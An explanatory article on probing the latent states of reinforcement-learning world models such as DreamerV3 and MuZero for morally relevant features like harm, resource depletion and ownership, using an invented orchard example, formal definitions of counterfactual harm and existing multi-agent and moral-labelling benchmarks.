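# Probing the latent states of learned world models for morally relevant features

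## What is a recurrent world model, and what does a probe do?

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change as an agent acts. The agent learns the model from experience and uses the predictions to improve its behaviour. At each step, the model condenses the agent's situation into a latent state, a vector that can contain thousands of numbers. Researchers study these vectors with probes, which are small models trained to predict a labelled fact from the vector alone. They have mostly looked for physical facts, such as the position of a cube or the speed of a cart. Few studies have examined whether the vectors also encode morally relevant facts.

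Suppose an agent gathers apples in a simulated village and earns one point per apple. Its world model predicts where each route leads. The agent takes the highest-scoring route, which goes through a neighbour's orchard, and strips every tree. The model's prediction for that route includes a vector for the moment when the last tree is bare. That vector very probably reflects a full basket, since the basket sets the score. It may also reflect that the apples were the neighbour's, that the neighbour now has nothing to eat, or that the trees will not recover. Whether it does depends on how the model builds its latent state and on how the probe reads it.

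### Agents, rewards and hidden states

A reinforcement-learning agent acts step by step. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, a single number that the designer of the task has defined. Its policy is the rule for picking actions, in practice a network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

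$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, set the discount factor of their agent DreamerV3 to 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under its current policy.

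Agents rarely observe the whole state of their environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the observation as $x_t = g(s_t)$, a function of the hidden state $s_t$. One video frame shows where a cart is but not how fast it is moving, and one glimpse of an orchard shows fruit but not who planted the trees. The agent has to infer such facts from earlier observations, which requires some form of memory, and that memory is an obvious place to look for a fact like ownership.

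A model-free agent learns its policy directly from rewarded experience. A model-based agent also learns the environment's dynamics, so it can try out actions in the model instead of in the world. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves "trajectory" for a sequence of real steps and "rollout" for a simulated one. Oh also warns that authors use "world model" loosely, sometimes for any predictive structure inside a large network. The orchard question concerns the explicit kind, which has a dynamics function that researchers can run forward on its own.

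### One step of a recurrent state-space model

The recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, dates from PlaNet, an agent of 2019, and the Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3 all use it. Its latent state joins a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a sampled part $z_t$. In DreamerV3 one time step consists of six computations, where ∼ means "drawn from a probability distribution":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory update:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
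\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{continue head:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{image decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The memory update combines the previous memory, the previous sample and the last action. It does not yet use the new observation $x_t$. The function $f$ is a gated recurrent unit, a standard recurrent network that learns how much of its old contents to keep and how much to overwrite. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same agent, describes a default version with 200 million parameters and a memory of 8,192 numbers.

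The model then forms two distributions over the sampled part, $z_t$. The posterior $q$ uses the memory and the current observation, while the prior $p$ uses the memory alone. In the first Dreamer, $z_t$ is continuous; in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, it is discrete (*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, 2026). In the orchard, suppose the agent is walking behind a hedge. Its memory may hold a trace of the neighbour, who was picking under the nearest tree a few seconds ago. The prior spreads its probability over "still there" and "gone". Once the agent rounds the hedge and can see the tree, the posterior shifts its probability to whichever is true.

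Three output networks, or heads, read the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. They predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself, which for an agent with a camera means an image. Hafner and colleagues train the whole model on stored experience by minimising, over each sequence,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

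$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction loss penalises errors by the three heads. The other two terms contain the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$, which is zero when the prior matches the posterior and grows as the observation departs from what the memory predicted. If the prior gave a 50% chance that the neighbour was present and the observation shows for certain whether it is, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

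The same divergence appears twice so that the stop-gradient operator, sg, can hold a different side fixed each time. The dynamics loss moves the prior towards the posterior, so the memory gets better at predicting what comes next. The representation loss moves the posterior towards the prior, so the encoder learns to record things that are easier to predict, and its weight of 0.1 keeps this effect small. Without some limit, the model could make its predictions trivially accurate by recording nothing about the observation. Clipping guards against this by switching both terms off when the divergence falls below 1 nat. The loss has no terms for owners, victims or next year's harvest, and which information the latent state keeps under this loss is a separate question.

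### Imagined rollouts

A trained prior lets the model run without any observations. The model starts from a latent state that it computed with the posterior from stored experience. The actor, which is Dreamer's policy network, picks an action from that state, and the memory update computes $h_{t+1}$. There is no $x_{t+1}$ to encode, so the prior supplies $\hat z_{t+1}$. The reward and continue heads make their predictions from the new state, and the loop repeats. This works because the recurrent function accepts either $(h_t, z_t)$ or $(h_t, \hat z_t)$ as input, as *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) explains. The result is an imagined rollout, a sequence of latent states with predicted rewards attached. During a rollout, the image decoder is needed only to produce pictures for human readers.

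DreamerV3's rollouts are short, with a horizon of 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each imagined state and so stands in for everything beyond the horizon. The actor learns from returns that mix predicted rewards with the critic's estimates $v_t$:

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big)$$

DreamerV3 acts 20 times a second in the video game *Minecraft*, so a 16-step rollout covers 0.8 seconds. An orchard that empties over several minutes would take far too long to fit in a single rollout. This depletion could affect the actor's training only through the critic's estimate of future reward.

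DreamerV3 plans during training. When it acts in the environment, it samples from the actor without looking ahead, so it would not work out a route through the orchard at that point. Other agents search at decision time. TD-MPC2 combines a policy network with a planner that tests action sequences in the model, and LeWM, which learns without any reward, relies entirely on such a planner to choose actions. To find out what an agent's model predicted when the agent chose the orchard, a researcher would record the planner's rollouts for TD-MPC2 or LeWM, but would have to generate rollouts specially for DreamerV3.

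### Which current world models are recurrent

DreamerV3 is the standard example of a recurrent world model. Hafner and colleagues ran it with one configuration on more than 150 tasks, where it outperformed specialised methods, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch without human data. Two 2026 papers build on it. *DreamLander* applies it to a simulated planetary lander, and *R2-Dreamer* keeps the RSSM but removes the image decoder.

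Its successor, Dreamer 4, is not recurrent. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the RSSM with two transformers, networks that relate the elements of a sequence to one another directly instead of passing a memory along. A tokeniser compresses each video frame into a set of vectors. A dynamics model predicts the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions, starting from noise and removing it in four passes. The team trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and improved the policy entirely inside the model. The agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes without having practised in the game. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, built on a 350-million-parameter model of the same type.

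For a probe, the important difference between these models is how they retain information about the past. Dreamer 4 has no $h$ and instead uses a window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, so it has no information about an earlier event unless the event left a visible mark. An RSSM's memory has no fixed cut-off, though a fact may not survive thousands of updates. If the agent saw the neighbour plant the trees ten minutes ago, an RSSM, unlike Dreamer 4, could in principle still represent that event.

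| World model | How it carries the past | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer | Recurrent memory | $h$, $z$ or both |
| Dreamer 4 | Transformer over the last 9.6 seconds | Tokeniser vectors, or activations inside the dynamics model |
| TD-MPC2 (from images) | The last three frames | Encoder output |
| LeWM (from images) | The last three frames | Encoder output |

Several other world models, including IRIS, TWM and TWISTER, also use transformers. Recurrent models are still being developed, but they are no longer the only leading world models, so a probing result from an RSSM does not necessarily apply to the others.

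### Training a probe

A probe turns the orchard question into a prediction problem. Researchers run the agent and save its latent state at every step. For each step, they also compute the true value of the feature with a label function, a rule applied to the simulator's records, such as "an apple that belonged to the neighbour entered the agent's basket within the last ten steps". They then freeze the world model so that it can't adapt to the test, and train the probe to predict the feature's value from the saved latent state.

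A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent coordinates,

$$\hat y = w \cdot s + b,$$

where $s$ is the latent state, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe's answer is yes when $\hat y$ passes a threshold. For a quantity, such as the number of apples left on the trees, $\hat y$ is itself the estimate. A common way to fit the weights is ridge regression, which minimises

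$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot s_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term keeps the weights small. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) uses this method with $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and holds out a fixed 20% of the data for testing. The vector $w$ is a direction in latent space, and a linear probe succeeds when the feature rises and falls along a single direction.

A nonlinear probe has hidden layers of its own and can pick up more complex arrangements of information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use a small multilayer network, or MLP, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) fitted both linear and MLP probes on the same 50,000 latent states per environment and tested them on 5,000. In the Two-Room environment, an added training target made the agent's position harder to read with a linear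 probe but easier to read with an MLP, which means the model held better information about position in a less linear form.

The test data must come from different episodes than the training data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if frames were split at random, the probe could score well by memorizing training frames that closely match the test frames. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider split their data by complete episodes, as does *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), for this reason or a similar one. All of these probes predict physical variables. The procedure would be the same for theft, but the label function would be much harder to write.

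### Scores

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the probe gets right. It misleads when a feature is rare. If the agent steals in 20 of 1,000 test steps, a probe that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but detects none of the thefts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy when the feature is present and its accuracy when the feature is absent. The same probe gets 0% on the thefts and 100% on the other steps, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. Harm and theft are rare in most simulated play, so balanced accuracy is usually the better measure for them.

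For quantities the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Scores can fall below zero. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, a linear probe for the physical state of a block-pushing task reached 0.90 on LeWM, and −6.14 on a deliberately degraded variant of it. None of these scores has a fixed pass mark, and a high one can reflect the probe's own capacity or a mere correlate of the feature.

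### Which states the probe reads

In an RSSM, a probe can take $h_t$, $z_t$ or both, and the choice affects what a successful probe shows. The memory $h_t$ is computed before the current observation arrives. If a probe on $h_t$ alone can predict that the orchard has an owner, the model has carried that fact over from earlier steps or inferred it from them. A probe on $z_t$ may only be detecting a fence in the current image, although $z_t$ also depends on the memory. A probe on both is the most likely to find a feature, but it gives the least information about where the feature came from. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, fed both parts into a layer that predicts named concepts in robot scenes, such as whether the robot has grasped something, and reports a mean accuracy of 91.9%. That layer is not a probe, because it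 is part of the world model, and the concepts it predicts are physical.

A probe can also read observed states, which come from the posterior, or imagined ones, which come from the prior. Only imagined states can be used to test whether the model *predicts* the stripped orchard before the agent gets there, but they are less reliable. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM the recorded actions from 100-step episodes in three simple physics tasks, and compared the imagined latent states with those each model inferred from the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. So a probe may fail on imagined states because the rollout has drifted, even if the feature is still readable in observed ones. Testing the same probe on both kinds of state helps to distinguish this from a feature that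 isn't readable in either.

Imagined states are also hard to label, because the simulator has no record of events that never took place. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this problem by replaying actions whose real outcome they already have. For a rollout in which the actor picks its own actions, a researcher would have to reset the simulator to the starting moment, carry out the imagined actions there and label what happens. In the orchard, these labels would only be approximate, since the neighbour may behave differently the second time.

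## What would count as harm, depletion or ownership in a latent state?

A label function for theft is hard to write partly because we have to decide what kind of thing to label. "B has three fewer apples because of what A did" states a morally relevant feature, which is a describable fact that bears on whether A acted rightly. "A acted wrongly" is a verdict, and two people who agree on every fact about the orchard may still disagree about it.

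Our verdict on an act can change while a feature of it, such as a broken promise, stays the same. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We judge it right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

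Simulated worlds contain similar cases. In the game Commons Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) notes that maximising the group's welfare in this game would require agents to attack players who overharvest. A probe could correctly detect harm in such an attack without settling whether the attack was justified.

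### Could one probe detect "wrong"?

Researchers could train a probe directly on moral verdicts instead of on morally relevant features. Whether such a probe could work beyond its training cases depends partly on a dispute that John McDowell began in 1981. Philosophers widely accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. McDowell argued that, even so, wrong acts may have nothing in common that a person could pick out without already having the concept of wrongness, which is known as the shapelessness thesis. Väyrynen explains in *Shapelessness in Context* that the thesis is a claim in principle, so a descriptive pattern would still count as a shape even if it were too complicated to put into words.

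Jonathan Dancy reached a similar view by considering how reasons work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it on one occasion and a reason not to make it on another. Dancy holds that every reason can vary in this way, and that moral judgement therefore does not depend on a set of principles.

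Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out and disputes two replies from Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The first is that people learn "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, so they must have learned some pattern, even if it is a long disjunction (the act has property F1, or F2, or F3). The second is that words apply because of how things are, so if wrong acts had no pattern at the descriptive level, it would be incredible that people apply the word to them so consistently.

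Tsu answers that people may learn a concept from typical examples instead of a shared property. This account better explains why people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. People also apply "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. These replies weaken the argument from competence, but they don't establish shapelessness, and McDowell claimed only that there *need* be no pattern. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and suspects that if it holds at all, it also holds for many non-moral words.

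If McDowell and Dancy are right, a probe trained on verdicts about theft and assault could fit all of those cases and have nothing to carry over to betrayal. More data would lengthen the list of cases it handles without giving it a rule. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, there is a pattern to learn, but a linear probe might still miss it. Suppose the latent state has a separate direction for each of F1, F2 and F3, with value 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise. A plain disjunction is then easy, because the probe can add the three values and answer yes when

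$$F_1 + F_2 + F_3 \geq 1 .$$

Harm is harder to detect with a linear probe when the same consideration counts for an act in one situation and against it in another. Watering a neighbour's tree saves it in a drought and rots its roots in a flood, while leaving it alone harms it in a drought and spares it in a flood. No weighted sum of "watered" and "drought", with a single threshold, separates the two damaging combinations from the two harmless ones. A linear probe would succeed only if the latent state already had a direction for the combination.

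It is therefore more promising to probe for features and leave verdicts to people. Features can also be hard to define. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's view that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble". A researcher can stipulate a definition for one simulator, but a good score then applies only to harm under that definition.

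### An orchard with numbers

In this invented example, agents A and B share an orchard with one patch of four apples. B picks two apples a day, or whatever is left if there are fewer. If at least two apples are still hanging overnight, the patch grows two more, up to a total of four. On the third morning, before B arrives, A takes three.

| B's harvest | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
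| A takes nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A takes three on day 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

### Harm needs a baseline

B ends up with five apples, having started with none. A label function that compared B before and after would record a gain. Most definitions of harm compare the victim's outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the most widely accepted of these definitions into mathematical form. For an act $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm relative to a default action $\bar a$ is

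$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\},$$

where $U$ is the victim's utility and $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes that the default action might have produced. Nothing in the orchard is random. If B's utility is the number of apples B gathers and the default is that A takes nothing, the formula reduces to $\max\{0, 8-5\} = 3$.

When outcomes depend on chance, harm cannot be identified from their frequencies alone. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of the total. To label harm in a simulator, a researcher has to rerun the simulation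 from the moment of the act with the same random draws, changing only the act, so that luck doesn't account for any difference in outcome.

The choice of default also changes the label, even when every event in the orchard stays the same:

| Default action | B's total under the default | Label for A's taking three |
|---|---|---|
| A takes nothing | 8 | Harm of 3 |
| A takes one, the share that local custom allows | 7 | Harm of 2 |
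| A takes three, because the tree is A's | 5 | No harm |

Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default, and treat the choice as part of the question. The same act and outcome can be harmful under one default and harmless under another. Someone who decides against giving a friend a set of golf clubs does not harm the friend, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for harms the customer.

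Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility* instead. By their definition, A's act harms B if B's utility ends up below the default and if A's choice of that act over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. They scale utilities from 0 to 1, so if eight apples count as 1, B's five count as 0.625. If B could reasonably expect six apples, the default is 0.75 and A has harmed B. If B could reasonably expect only four, the default is 0.5 and A has not harmed B, although B still lost three apples because of A's act. In their own example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

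Each side has a counterexample to the other. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is standard practice, the doctor took it, so the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues would instead use no treatment as the default in such a case. They object to definitions that count only bad outcomes as harms, because a thief who takes half of someone's lottery jackpot leaves the victim rich but has surely harmed them. Beckers and colleagues could set the default utility at the full jackpot. Both fixes require someone to make a judgement about the particular case. A default action seems more practical for labelling a simulator, because a researcher can run the action and read off the result, while a default utility has to come from outside the simulation.

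Other agents can also change the result. Suppose that a third agent, C, would have taken the same three apples a moment later if A had not. B then gathers five either way, and the formula gives zero. Both groups can recover the intuitive answer by holding C to what C actually did, which was nothing, so that B's total without A's act is again eight. But causal structure alone does not determine when to do this. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals $1 and thereby prevents a rival from stealing $2 with a bystander who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Intuitively the thief harms the victim and the bystander does not, but the two stories have the same causal structure, so a label function that used only this structure could not separate them. A researcher can compute harm both with and without the effects that pass through other agents, and state which number the probe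 learned to predict.

### Depletion needs a threshold

A depletion label depends on the stock, the rate of regrowth and the level at which regrowth stops. If $S_t$ is the stock on the morning of day $t$ and $H_t$ is that day's total harvest, the orchard follows

$$S_{t+1} = \min\{4,\ s_t + g(s_t)\}, \qquad s_t = S_t - H_t, \qquad g(s) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } s \geq 2\\ 0 & \text{if } s < 2.\end{cases}$$

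After A's visit, one apple is still hanging, but the patch can no longer recover. A label function that marked collapse only when the tree was empty would mark it too late. The collapse also makes the harm grow over time, from three apples lost to B over four days to 11 over eight, so a harm label has to specify the period it covers.

The depletion label also doesn't identify who is responsible. If A had taken only one apple on day 3, B's usual two would have left one apple and the patch would still have collapsed. Neither agent's harvest alone would have been enough to collapse the patch.

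Real environments are less clear-cut. In the original Commons Harvest, from DeepMind's multi-agent suite Melting Pot, a picked apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives the probability per step as 0.025 with three or more neighbours, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. If the neighbours stay as they are, regrowth therefore takes an average of 40 steps with three or more, 200 with two and 1,000 with one. A patch with one apple left can recover in principle, but too slowly for an agent that needs food soon. A researcher could label a patch depleted at zero apples or at one, and the two labels would disagree only on patches with one apple left, where restraint still matters.

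Depletion becomes morally relevant when others depend on the resource. The number of apples in a patch is a physical variable, and the label "collapsed" also describes only the patch. A probe that decodes the remaining stock therefore detects a proxy for the morally relevant feature, unless its labels also cover who will be left without apples.

### Ownership needs a history and a convention

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes ownership as a relationship between an agent and an item that typically gives the agent rights others lack. These usually include the rights to use the item, exclude others from it and transfer it. Scholars disagree about whether any one of these rights is essential, and some hold that no particular combination is essential either. Ownership also differs from the feeling of ownership. For example, a regular visitor to a library may come to feel that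 a table there is theirs, but other people would not take the visitor's side in a dispute over it.

A label function for ownership therefore needs a log of past events and a rule for interpreting them. Suppose B planted a tree and A has watered it ever since. The tree belongs to B if planting confers ownership, but to A if tending does. Philosophers have long disputed whether such rules are purely conventional or have some natural basis. The talk abstract *Ownership and Convention* describes experiments suggesting that people mostly treat property norms as conventional, though they do not accept just any convention as genuine. In a simulator, the researcher has to specify the convention explicitly. To label an act as theft, the function also needs a record of whether the owner gave permission.

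### One frame, a memory or two rollouts

A camera frame from the third morning, just after A has picked, shows one apple on the tree and three in A's basket. The model can infer collapse from this frame alone if it has learned from experience that a patch with fewer than two apples stays bare. If the patch were out of view, the model would have to keep the stock in memory.

Who owns a tree depends on who planted it, which the frame does not show. The frame is identical, pixel for pixel, whether A or B planted the tree. A probe that receives only an encoding of the frame must give the same answer in both cases, so its balanced accuracy cannot exceed 50%. To do better, it needs a latent state that retains who planted the tree, as an RSSM's memory might. The test works only if the frames match. If agents tended to stay near the trees they had planted, the probe could score well by measuring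 each agent's distance from the tree.

Harm is different because the eight apples B would have had never existed, so even a perfect memory of the four days would contain only the five. To compute the label, a researcher runs the simulator twice from the third morning, once with A's act and once with the default. The researcher can make the same comparison inside a world model that predicts far enough ahead, by starting two imagined rollouts from one latent state, decoding B's basket at the end of each and subtracting. A model could therefore predict everything needed to work out the harm without storing "harm" in any single latent state.

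A probe on one latent state might still predict the three lost apples. B's habits are regular, so the loss follows from the stock before A's visit and the number of apples A took. Such a probe would have learned the circumstances in which harm occurs in this orchard, and it could fail if B's habits changed. If the default depends on whose tree it is, the harm label also requires a memory, as ownership does.

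### Environments that already supply labels

Commons Harvest comes closest to supplying ready-made depletion labels. Its simulator tracks every apple and every agent's reward, so a researcher can compute the stock, the regrowth probability and the collapse of a patch at each step. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), each agent observes only a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead and one behind. A patch that an agent has just left soon drops out of view, which makes the environment a fair test of memory. HarvestPatch, a variant in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), arranges the apples in separate patches, each of which is permanently lost once it is empty. The last apple in a patch is an "endangered apple", and a label function can precisely detect when an agent takes it.

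In a related game, Clean Up, the threshold is a level of river pollution. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that growth stops when pollution reaches 40%. If a probe detected depletion in both games, it would be less likely to be tracking only the number of apples.

None of these games has owners in the full sense. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer suite with the same regrowth rule, includes a version of Commons Harvest in which two players have to cooperate to defend patches. Defending a patch is only a proxy for ownership, because the defenders have no recognised right to exclude others. In Melting Pot's Allelopathic Harvest, players recolour unripe berries with a planting beam. A researcher could log who planted what and add a convention that planters own the crop, but the game would attach no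 consequences to that label.

For harm, these environments record each player's reward, which can serve as the victim's utility, but the researcher has to produce the second run. SafeLife measures something closer to damage to surroundings. It adds an agent that moves through and disturbs the world of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) grades agents on both their reward and their unnecessary side effects. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the side-effect score averages the state of the world over a series of steps after the episode ends, so it can include delayed damage. That score covers a whole episode, but SafeLife can also produce an impact penalty at every step, which suits probing better. Because the cells have no interests, a side effect is a stand-in for harm to another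 agent.

Two collections of text games have explicitly moral labels. Jiminy Cricket consists of 25 adventure games. According to *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), students spent six months reading the games' source code line by line and marking the lines that correspond to morally salient events. The labels record whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how severe it is. MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, covers 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, which a language model labelled for ethical violations, harm to others' wellbeing and the pursuit of power. Both collections include situations that no apple game contains, such as deception and betrayal. But "good" and "bad" are already moral judgements, so a probe trained on these labels would learn to predict the judgements of the students or the language model.

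## Does training make a world model keep features that earn no reward?

A label function for B's lost apples helps a probe only if the latent state contains information about them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model only has to capture the properties that suit its purpose, and agent A's purpose is to gather apples for itself. Whether A's world model also keeps track of B depends on which errors its training penalises. Dreamer penalises errors in reconstructed observations. Another agent, MuZero, penalises errors in predicted rewards, values and actions. TD-MPC2 and LeWM (LeWorldModel) penalise errors in the predicted next latent state.

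If B's loss never changes anything that A later sees or earns, none of these objectives can require the latent state to contain it when the model is trained on A's experience. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models that a developer builds to test an agent before release, and argues that such a model needs only the variables that make a difference to the agent, since two models that link the same actions to the same outcomes look identical to the agent. The same reasoning applies to a model that the agent learns for itself. Usually B's loss does leave a trace, such as a half-empty basket or a change in B's route, and the objectives differ in which traces they count.

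### Reconstructing observations

Dreamer's image loss does not depend on whether a visible object matters for reward. If B's basket is in view and holds five apples instead of eight, the two images differ, and a latent state that doesn't distinguish them will produce some wrong pixels. Training therefore pushes the model to store B's loss of apples, even though A earns no reward from it.

The reason may be weak, because the penalty for leaving out an object depends on how much of the image it fills. With a decoder of fixed variance, the image loss is a sum of squared pixel errors. Suppose three apples take up four pixels of a 96 by 96 image, and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out the apples adds at most 4 × 1² = 4 to the loss, while an error of 2% in the brightness of every pixel adds 9,216 × 0.02², or about 3.7. A model with limited capacity may therefore do just as well by getting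 the overall brightness right as by getting the apples right. Errors in the predicted reward give the model a further reason to keep the apples that A is about to pick, but not B's apples.

An event outside A's view contributes no pixels to A's images. The memory $h_t$ could still retain it if it helps to predict later images, for instance if B moves to another patch after a theft. DreamerV3's clipping also weakens the training pressure to retain such events. The divergence of 0.69 nats in the hedge example is below the 1-nat floor, so if nothing else in the scene were uncertain, that step would not train the memory to predict the neighbour better. Real scenes usually contain enough other uncertainty to raise the divergence above the floor.

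### Predicting only what affects the agent's return

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which never has to reconstruct an observation. One network encodes the observation as a latent state, a second predicts the next latent state and the reward, and a third outputs a policy and a value. A tree search uses all three to choose an action. During training, the model runs forward for $K$ steps alongside a recorded episode and minimises

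$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(\ell^{p}_k + \ell^{v}_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}_k + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell^p$, $\ell^v$ and $\ell^r$ are the errors in policy, value and reward, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

The theory behind this design is value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain it through the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value from the next $k$ rewards and a value function $v$ applied to the state after them:

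$$(\mathcal{T}^k_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k v(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big].$$

A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the correct update for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets. As $k$, the number of times the update is applied, grows without limit, the model only has to give the correct value for each policy. A model that does this for all deterministic policies is good enough for optimal planning, whatever else it leaves out.

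Suppose two states of the orchard differ only in B's basket, which holds five apples in one and eight in the other. If B never reacts, A's future rewards are the same in both states under every policy, so a value-equivalent model can merge the states and still plan perfectly. If B starts guarding the trees after a theft, A's later harvests shrink, and the model has to keep enough information to predict the guarding. That information represents the harm B can do to A, which is only a proxy for what B has lost. A probe could not distinguish that harm from B's loss in an orchard where B retaliates after every loss, but it could if some neighbours tolerated theft while others guarded trees that nobody had touched.

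A value-equivalent model may drop B's loss but doesn't have to, and trained MuZero models aren't fully value-equivalent anyway. He and colleagues trained 30 agents in each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 in the video game Breakout. The models predicted the next few rewards accurately, but their errors grew the further ahead they predicted, even for the policy that had collected their training data. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to take. When the team removed the policy network's guidance from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

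This is a problem for measuring harm with two imagined rollouts. If A nearly always takes the apples, the model is least reliable for the actions in the rollout where A leaves them alone. The calculated harm could then be wrong even if B's basket were perfectly readable.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder together with the MuZero agent to turn its latent states back into pictures, so their results describe a MuZero with an added reconstruction loss. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the decoded stones were accurate for positions like those in recent training. In Breakout the ball was missing, and in Ms. Pacman the ghosts were blurred. The pictures got worse as the model ran further ahead without new observations, especially for small moving objects.

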